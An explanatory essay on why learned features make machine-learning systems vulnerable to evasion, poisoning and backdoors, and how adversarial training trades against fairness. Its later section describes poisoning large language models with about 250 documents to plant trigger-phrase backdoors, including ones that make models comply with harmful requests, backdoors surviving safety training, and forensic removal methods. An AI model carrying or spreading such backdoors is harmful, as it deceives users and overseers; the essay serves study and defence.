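# Learned features as a security weakness in AI systems, and the conflict between security measures and fairness

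## Features, attacks, defences and fairness: the basic ideas

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Email providers use the resulting models to filter spam, and banks use them to detect fraud. These models rely on features, which are properties of their input. Engineers chose the features by hand in older systems, but most current systems find their own during training. This has made them more accurate and, on one influential view, easier to trick. Researchers have found that some defences lower accuracy more for some categories or groups than for others, so security can conflict with fairness. It can also conflict with openness, because a company may protect a system by telling the public less about it.

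### Features, chosen and learned

Suppose an engineer writes a spam filter that counts the links and exclamation marks in each email, checks for the word "click", and blocks any message whose total is too high. Each count is a hand-designed feature, meaning that a person chose it and knows what it measures. *A Plan for Spam*, a 2002 essay by the programmer Paul Graham, describes about six months of this kind of work. Checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate emails mistaken for spam). The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and false positives rose as he made the rules stricter.

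Graham moved to a statistical filter, which judges the whole content of an email by its similarity to earlier spam. Graham (2002) claimed in December of that year that such filters routinely caught over 99% of current spam with almost no false positives. In the simplest version, a person still chooses words as the things to count, and training sets how much each word matters.

For a neural network, the engineer supplies each email as a list of numbers with a label (spam or legitimate), and training adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels. In the process, the network forms intermediate quantities, called learned features, that help it answer. The engineer doesn't specify these features, and often nobody can name them. One might rise when a message combines urgency with talk of payment, and another when the message has a pattern of spacing that nobody has noticed.

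A separate step, called vectorization, turns words into numbers. Gmail's spam filter does this with a component named RETVec. The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023) reported Google's own figures, which showed that RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline and lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%.

A more exact definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number, so the count of links in an email and the "furriness" of an animal in a photograph both qualify. In their simplified model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and answers according to the sign of the total:

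$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_f w_f \, f(x)\Big)$$

Let the correct label $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and scale each feature $f$ so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right answer. Ordinary training uses any such feature, whether or not a human would recognise it.

A non-robust feature helps predict the right answer on ordinary data, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. For example, if legitimate mail in a spam filter's training set often contains a certain invisible formatting character, the filter can rely on that character with good results until spammers start adding it to their advertisements.

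### Ways to attack a model

The pasted character is an example of evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. Google's *improving text classification* (2023) reports that spammers try to get past the company's spam filter by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, inserting invisible characters, and stuffing messages with keywords.

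Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and targets the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a case from 2008. Researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails came to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block genuine messages.

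A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model respond to a secret trigger. An attacker might take spam that contains an odd phrase, label it "legitimate" and add it to a spam filter's training set. The trained filter then works normally, except that it lets through any message containing that phrase. Many organisations also build on models trained by others, which may already contain backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that relying on such models increases exposure to this risk.

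Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data, usually from differences in how the model behaves on records it was and was not trained on. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences interact, gives examples where the presence of a record is enough to reveal that someone uses a dating app or has a health condition.

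Each attack has its own defences. Developers can defend against poisoning by deleting unusual training data (outlier removal), and against membership inference by limiting how much any one record influences the model (differential privacy). The best-studied defence against evasion is adversarial training, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

### The worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label and $f_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that training has set. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

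$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a car. For images, researchers often cap the change to each colour value. A common budget is 8/255, which allows each value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

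The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any that have exceeded the budget. The attacker repeats these steps until the loss stops growing.

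The calculation requires access to the inside of the model, which security researchers call the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, which is closer to the position of most real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, so hiding the inside of the model protects it less than one might expect.

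The budget suits images better than email, because a pixel can change very slightly and a letter cannot. An altered message must also still make sense to its reader. For text, $\varepsilon$ might therefore be the number of characters swapped. Real attackers may also use no optimisation at all. In one study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which Vassilev and colleagues summarise, researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Measuring resistance within a budget is useful, but it covers only some of the ways people evade deployed systems.

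### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's. For each example in the training set $D$, the developer finds the worst change within the budget, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

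Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model on those examples. In practice, the search only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but did not prove it. Later attacks broke many rival defences, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still counted adversarial training among the three classes of defence against evasion that had proved resilient. They added that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

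Two error rates make that cost visible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, define them as follows:

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big(\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta) \neq y\big)$$

Standard error is the share of mistakes a model makes on unaltered inputs. Robust error is the share it makes when an attacker may alter each input within the budget. Robust error is never lower than standard error, because the attacker can leave every input unchanged.

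Xu and colleagues measured standard and robust error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with an attack budget of 8/255. After ordinary training, the network's standard error was around 7% in each category, give or take 5 points, and its robust error was 100%, meaning the attack succeeded on every image. After adversarial training, average standard error roughly doubled to 15.5%, while average robust error fell to 56.4%. Out of 100 photographs, the second network got about 16 wrong with no attacker present, and an attacker could make it get about 41 more wrong.

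### What counts as fair

An average conceals who bears the mistakes. The simplest measure of group disparity is the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups of people, which Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes as

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \max_{a,b} \big[\text{acc}(a) - \text{acc}(b)\big]$$

where $a$ and $b$ range over the groups. Two other measures look at what the model decides. Demographic parity requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal error rates. Among people who deserve a favourable decision, the same share in each group must get one, and the same must hold among people who do not deserve it.

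The invented figures below show how much these can differ. A spam filter handles 100 emails from each of two regions, and delivery counts as the favourable decision.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate emails sent | 80 | 80 |
| Spam emails sent | 20 | 20 |
| Legitimate emails delivered | 76 | 64 |
| Spam emails delivered | 4 | 16 |
| **Share of all email delivered** | **80%** | **80%** |
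| **Share of legitimate email blocked** | **5%** | **20%** |
| **Share of spam delivered** | **20%** | **80%** |
| **Accuracy** | **92%** | **68%** |

The filter satisfies demographic parity, since it delivers 80 emails from each region, but it badly fails equalised odds. An honest sender in region B is four times as likely to lose a message, and the accuracy gap is 24 points. Hardt and colleagues point out that this pattern can arise unintentionally when developers have little training data from one group.

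A filter can also satisfy equalised odds without satisfying demographic parity. If 40 of region B's 100 emails were spam and the filter made no mistakes, it would deliver 80 emails from A and 60 from B. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity as a goal because it can rule out a perfect predictor in this way.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose a spam filter makes 10 mistakes in each region, but in A it lets through 10 spam emails and in B it blocks 10 legitimate ones. The accuracy gap is zero, yet only senders in B have legitimate emails blocked. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists equality of accuracy, demographic parity (which it calls statistical parity) and equality of odds as separate definitions. Cresswell notes that, provably, no model can satisfy several of the common definitions of group fairness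 at once. A claim that a defence "harms fairness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the fairness measure.

### Categories of object and groups of people

Much of the evidence on security and fairness concerns class-wise disparity, the difference in a model's error between the categories it sorts things into, rather than differences between regions or ethnic groups. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarially trained network had a standard error of about a third on cats and 6.1% on cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), which uses "fairness" to mean fairness between classes, reported such gaps across many datasets and network designs and found that adversarial training seemed to widen them.

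Applying findings about classes to fairness between people needs an argument, since misclassifying a photograph of a cat wrongs nobody. Xu and colleagues argue by analogy that a face identification system that went through adversarial training might give different ethnic communities different levels of safety. The analogy is plausible for face identification, where each class is one person, so a gap between classes is already a gap between people. It is weaker for a spam filter, because senders of every background appear in both of its classes, spam and legitimate mail. There the gap between classes could grow while robustness stayed equal across groups of senders, or the reverse. Evidence about classes and evidence about groups nevertheless often appear together. In a 2025 review of the field, Cresswell lists wider class-wise gaps among the ways robustness harms fairness.

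### Trustworthiness

Standards bodies use the term "trustworthiness" for the set of properties they ask of AI systems, including security, fairness, privacy and explainability. Vassilev and colleagues write that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the machine learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both treat secure, robust and resilient operation as a critical element of trustworthy AI, but they also acknowledge trade-offs between the attributes. Researchers draw up similar lists. Cresswell lists fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (measuring how uncertain a model's outputs are), and mentions safety, accountability and human agency as further candidates.

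Explainability and openness matter here because they affect attackers as well as users. Both the person whose email the filter blocked and the spammer would like to know which features counted against them.

Researchers disagree about why learned features make AI systems vulnerable to attack, and about whether defending those systems must reduce fairness or another aspect of trustworthiness.

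## The case that learned features are the weak point

One explanation for these attacks is that the learned features themselves are the weakness. An engineer who writes a rule for a spam filter can consider who might influence it, but training keeps whatever features lower the loss, even if an outsider wrote some of the training data or a small change to the input would reverse a feature. On this view, a model can be open to attack even if the program contains no mistake and the model works exactly as its developers trained it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly write in NIST's catalogue that the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that threaten traditional software.

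### Four openings

Anyone who supplies training data can influence the features a model learns. A spammer could write around the rules in Graham's first filter but could not change them, whereas a filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from spammers' messages. In July 2022, two research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop where security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials compared flaws in AI with flaws in ordinary software. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), traces AI vulnerabilities in general to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers often cannot predict the result until training is finished.

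A model may also rely on patterns that no person would notice. A reviewer could read Graham's rules in a few minutes and object to one of them, but a neural network has no such list to read. Testing only partly makes up for this, because developers cannot try every input a user might submit.

Models can share weaknesses. If two companies train spam filters on similar mail, the filters may learn similar features, and a message that gets past one may get past the other. The same concern applies when many companies adapt one pretrained model (a large model that another developer has already trained on general data), though the evidence for this is thinner. Musser and colleagues caution that attacks may not carry over well between versions of a model that different users have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), and that frequent retraining can make a weakness short-lived.

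Flaws in a neural network are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Programmers can usually trace an ordinary flaw to particular lines of code and correct them. A network's behaviour comes from all its parameters together, so there is seldom one number to correct. Musser and colleagues warn that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, that this can lower its performance on ordinary inputs, and that some flaws may have no feasible repair. They expect developers to be more likely to leave systems with known weaknesses online and limit the damage by other means. Developers may also disagree about whether there is a flaw. A person who wears sunglasses to confuse a facial recognition system has altered the input on purpose, but the developers should probably have expected sunglasses.

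The workshop report does not treat the weaknesses of deep learning as different in kind from those of older machine learning, and in 2023 it cited only some evidence of attacks outside research settings. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that attackers or researchers had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions, and that the attacks had been growing steadily in sophistication and impact.

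### Replacing a hand-built part with a learned one

Researchers can test this view directly by replacing a hand-built component with a learned one and seeing which attacks become possible. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines databases and other software that use machine learning internally to run faster. For example, a database index gives the location of each entry. A learned index predicts the location from the entry's key (its identifying value), and if the prediction is slightly off, the database searches nearby. The user still gets the right entry, only later, so an attacker never sees the model's predictions and has to work from delays.

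Schuster and colleagues trace the added risk to two causes. Training carries information from past data into the system's later behaviour, where other users may be able to observe it. Developers also tend to train for good average performance, which leaves room for very bad performance on unusual inputs. The researchers surveyed nine kinds of learned component and left out any attack that learning did not make more likely. In all eight components that several users share, learning added a risk of poisoning and a risk that one user could find out about another's data by timing responses.

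They then attacked three systems. One was BAO, which Microsoft used in production and which learns from recent database queries how to choose a plan for running each new one. An attacker who submits a query and times the response can sometimes tell whether somebody else ran it recently. Schuster and colleagues simulated this for 167 complex queries. For a quarter of them, there was one plan, which the attacker could recognise from the timing, that indicated a recent run with more than 90% precision. However, BAO chose that plan in only about a quarter of the cases where somebody had run the query. In a separate timing test, the difference in response times almost vanished when the researchers switched the learning off.

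ALEX, a learned index that its designers tuned for average speed, used at most just over 10 gigabytes of memory when ordinary users added entries. When the researchers added entries chosen to trigger its worst case, ALEX used up all the memory of a 512-gigabyte server within about 15 minutes. On a machine with 16 gigabytes, it crashed in 14 seconds.

The most informative comparison is between PGM, a learned index with guaranteed limits on its worst-case speed, and the B-tree, a standard hand-designed index. The attacker could look up only their own 100 entries and tried to tell which of two patterns the victim's entries followed. In one configuration, PGM averaged 330 nanoseconds per lookup under one pattern and 276 under the other, while the B-tree averaged 185.2 and 185.5. PGM's speed reveals something about the entries because PGM fits itself to their values, whereas a B-tree depends only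 on their order.

Those figures come from a test in which the researchers rebuilt the index between lookups. Without that step, the B-tree's times also differed, at 112 and 99 nanoseconds, because processor caches keep recently used data close at hand and so adapt to what users do. Schuster and colleagues regard caches as an older example of the same risk. Their results therefore support a broader claim than the one about neural networks: a component that adapts to its users' data can leak that data, and one tuned for the average case can fail badly when somebody looks for the worst case.

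### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The attacks on databases slow a system down or reveal data. Explaining why a small change makes a classifier give the wrong answer takes a closer look at the features, and Ilyas and colleagues provide the best-known account. Their definitions build on the product $y \cdot f(x)$, which is positive when feature $f$ points to the correct label $y$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, they call a feature $\rho$-useful, for some positive number $\rho$, if

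$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ \ge\ \rho$$

They call it $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still points the right way, by at least $\gamma$ on average, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong answer on average.

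Suppose the invisible character from the earlier example appears in 80% of legitimate emails and 20% of spam. Let the feature equal −1 when the character is present and +1 when it is absent. The feature points the right way in 80% of emails and the wrong way in 20%, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An attacker who can add or delete one character can make it point the wrong way in every email, which lowers its score to −1. Suppose a second feature records whether the email contains a sales pitch, and also points the right way in 80% of emails. Changing one character leaves the sales pitch intact, so this feature scores 0.6 with or without the attacker.

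Nothing in ordinary training favors the second feature. In the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues, the loss falls as the weighted features agree more closely with the labels, whether or not those features are robust.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are common and strong enough to matter by building a training set in which, as far as possible, only those features could teach a network anything useful. They first trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs in the ordinary way. Then they picked a target category for each photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the photograph very slightly until the network classified it as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". A person looking at the finished set would see ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

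They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It did much better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common categories. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in one network, the new network should have done no better than guessing.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from a restricted version of ImageNet |
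|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports the harsher test, in which the researchers fixed the targets, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. When they chose targets at random, an image's visible content had almost no relation to its label, but here it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly, so the slight alterations must have carried information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

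One objection is that an alteration might add a little of the target's visible appearance. Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. The objection is weaker for the fixed version, where the visible features lead toward a wrong answer.

In a companion experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images. They started each new image from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's last layer of features responded as it had to the original. The rebuilt images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way did well on normal photographs and had considerable resistance to attack. When the researchers rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but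 had almost no resistance. They conclude that the vulnerability comes partly from the dataset and not only from the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified mathematical setting, where each category forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker can move a point equally far in any direction, but the clouds are narrower in some directions than in others. Where they are very narrow, a short step can carry a point towards the other category. A change that looks small to a person can therefore be large by the classifier's measure. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small. They also conclude that an explanation mentioning only features people recognise will leave out some of the features the model uses.

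Their experiments show that non-robust features cause vulnerability, but they acknowledge that there may be other causes. One possibility is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Preetum Nakkiran has also constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. The non-robust features account remains a starting point for work on defences. For instance, *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a premise for a faster form of adversarial training.

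### A hundred weak clues against one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small calculation to show why accurate models end up relying on fragile features. In its example, a classifier must decide whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct label with probability $p$ (for example, 0.95) and the opposite label otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features has a small mean $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1.

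A weak feature with a mean of 0.3 gives the right answer only about 62% of the time, and an engineer choosing features by hand might not bother with it. Averaging a hundred such features keeps the mean at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

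If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 in the wrong direction, the average of the weak features moves from 0.3 to −0.3. That is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, and keeps its sign.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy when the attacker shifts each feature by 0.6 |
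|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last row assumes that the classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature and weighs all the evidence correctly. Combining the two kinds of feature barely helps under attack, because a hundred weak features together far outweigh one strong feature that is wrong one time in twenty.

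No single shifted value would look odd, because a shift of 0.6 is smaller than the ordinary variation in each weak feature. The shift needed gets smaller as the number of weak features, $d$, grows, because a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to keep the average three standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 weak features, the mean can be as low as 0.03, and the attacker needs to shift each one by only 0.06.

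Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem on data of this kind. If the attacker can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, then in terms of the standard error $R_{\text{nat}}$ and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$,

$$1 - R_{\text{rob}} \ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p} \, R_{\text{nat}}$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction equals 19. A classifier that is 96% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one that is 99% accurate can reach at most 19%.

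The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by letting the weak features overrule the strong one in those cases. After the attacker shifts the weak features, an input whose strong feature is right looks just like one of those cases, so the classifier overrules the strong feature and makes a mistake. The factor of 19 arises because inputs whose strong feature is right are 19 times as common as inputs whose strong feature is wrong.

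Developers can change which features a classifier relies on by changing how they train it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features have a mean of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, where $d is the number of weak features (0.4 for a hundred), a standard method for training linear classifiers reaches more than 99% accuracy on unaltered data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training on the same data produces a classifier with 95% accuracy in both conditions.

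They also looked for the pattern in real data, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the correct digit, while a robust one dropped them. Training on the strongly correlated pixels alone produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. As the researchers added more of the weakly correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

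Researchers disagree about whether image classifiers must also trade accuracy for robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness (2020)* argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic", because images from different categories in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. That argument is more about how much accuracy is lost by defending a model than about the source of the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still finds an accurate, fragile one. The case against learned features requires only that training picks up fragile features when nothing is done to prevent it.

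### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model that somebody else trained separately, which researchers call transfer. This would be surprising if each model had its own accidental flaws, but it follows from the example of the hundred weak features. Any classifier that ordinary training produces from such data will rely on those features, so the same shift defeats all of these classifiers, even when their developers collected separate samples.

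Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this idea. They made adversarial examples with ResNet-50, a common image network, relabelled them with fixed targets as before, and trained networks of five different designs on them. A design that learns a lot from these images presumably picks up the same non-robust features as ResNet-50, so attacks made for ResNet-50 should fool it more easily. As predicted, attacks transferred more often to the designs that scored higher on normal photographs after this training. Five designs are a small sample, but a result by Nakkiran also supports the idea. He built adversarial examples that would not transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images well.

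Because attacks can transfer between models, keeping a model secret protects it less. A spammer who cannot see inside a company's filter can train a substitute on similar mail, find messages that get past the substitute, and try them on the real one. How well this works depends on how similar the two models' features are, which is why the warning from Musser and colleagues about separately fine-tuned versions matters.

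### Planting a feature in a large model

The non-robust features in these experiments were already present in honestly collected data. An attacker can also add a feature of their own by poisoning the training data. Large language models are exposed to poisoning because much of their training text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish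 after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. On this evidence, a bigger training set does little to dilute the poison, and it may give an attacker more places to insert documents because it usually draws on more sources. This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger.

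The planted behaviour can be quite specific. In another experiment, the researchers made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and phrases that merely resembled the trigger mostly did not cause the switch. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A company that adapts a shared pretrained model may therefore inherit a backdoor if the model was poisoned, and then partly remove it through further training. Safety training is also unreliable as a fix. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors they had deliberately trained into language models could survive standard safety training.

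In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied what such a backdoor consists of inside a model. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had given them harmless backdoors. A trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. To find features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or plain requests for translation, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers tested each candidate feature by removing it, to see whether the language switch stopped, and by adding it to prompts without a trigger, to see whether the switch occurred.

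In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Many of these only detected the trigger, and removing them rarely stopped the switch to another language. Others controlled the switch. Adding the most effective single feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. In another run, removing a group of features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by 79 percentage points. The German backdoor was much harder to set off this way, probably because the training data contained so little German.

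"Planting a feature" slightly simplifies what poisoning does. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits (2026)*, an earlier study of the same family of models, found that the components that respond to the triggers overlap with those that normally represent French or German. Poisoning had taught the models to recognise a new phrase and connected it to their existing components for producing French or German, so a defender who looks for a separate, abnormal-looking part may find nothing.

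The results also qualify the claim that nobody can repair a model without retraining it. Earlier work on Gaperon had shown that disrupting the whole pathway carrying the trigger's signal could suppress the backdoor but also damaged the model's normal abilities. Antoun and colleagues could intervene on much smaller parts. However, they knew the trigger in advance, which a defender usually would not, and could use it to find the features that responded to it.

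## Other explanations, and the record of hand-designed features

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples largely to non-robust features in the data. Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that networks behave too much like linear functions, so small changes to an input accumulate as they pass through the layers. Others pointed to the shape of the boundary between categories, or to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues write that researchers now expect several causes to contribute. They offer superposition as a candidate because, they argue, none of the earlier explanations uses the way a network represents its inputs to show why one small change fools it and another does not.

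### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space these dimensions form. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a layer that stores three features in two dimensions must let some of them overlap. Large networks have the same shortage. ResNet-18, a common image network, uses 512 numbers to sort images into 1,000 categories.

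Suppose a very small spam filter stores three features of an email in two numbers: whether it contains a sales pitch, whether it proposes meeting times, and whether it quotes an earlier conversation. Spreading the three directions evenly puts them 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big), \qquad v_3 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big)$$

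If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the email, the layer stores the sum $h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3$. A later layer reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ points in the direction $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h \ =\ a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from the other features. Here $v_j \cdot v_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ for every pair, so a push of 1 along one feature lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each.

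| Contents of the email | Reading for sales pitch | Reading for meeting times | Reading for quoted conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sales pitch and meeting times | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interference does no harm in the first row, because a network can treat negative readings as zero. In the last row, the three directions cancel out, and the layer stores the same two numbers as for an empty email. A spammer can therefore hide an intact sales pitch from the filter by adding meeting times and a quoted conversation. If honest emails seldom contain all three, training does little to prevent this arrangement.

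With more features, the attacker can change each one less. If a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This resembles the earlier example of a hundred weak clues, but each of those clues carried some information about the right answer. Here, the features may be unrelated to the target except that the network stores them in the same space.

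### The evidence from toy models and ResNet18

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, after studying very small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues from four lines of evidence that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

The first argument is a theoretical one, that superposition can explain six known facts about adversarial examples. One of these facts is that attacks look like noise to a person, which makes sense if the attacker is pushing many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target.

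Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer in the data led the networks to store more features per dimension, a measure of superposition. They then attacked each network by changing its inputs by up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, though it dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

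The third line of evidence runs in the other direction, from robustness to superposition. When Gorton and Lewis trained the toy networks adversarially, they stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

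The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One was an ordinary network, and adversarial training had made the others robust to increasingly large attacks. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many possible features. An autoencoder should make larger errors when it has more overlapping features to separate. The errors were smaller for the more robust networks. Adversarial examples also activated more features than normal photographs. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

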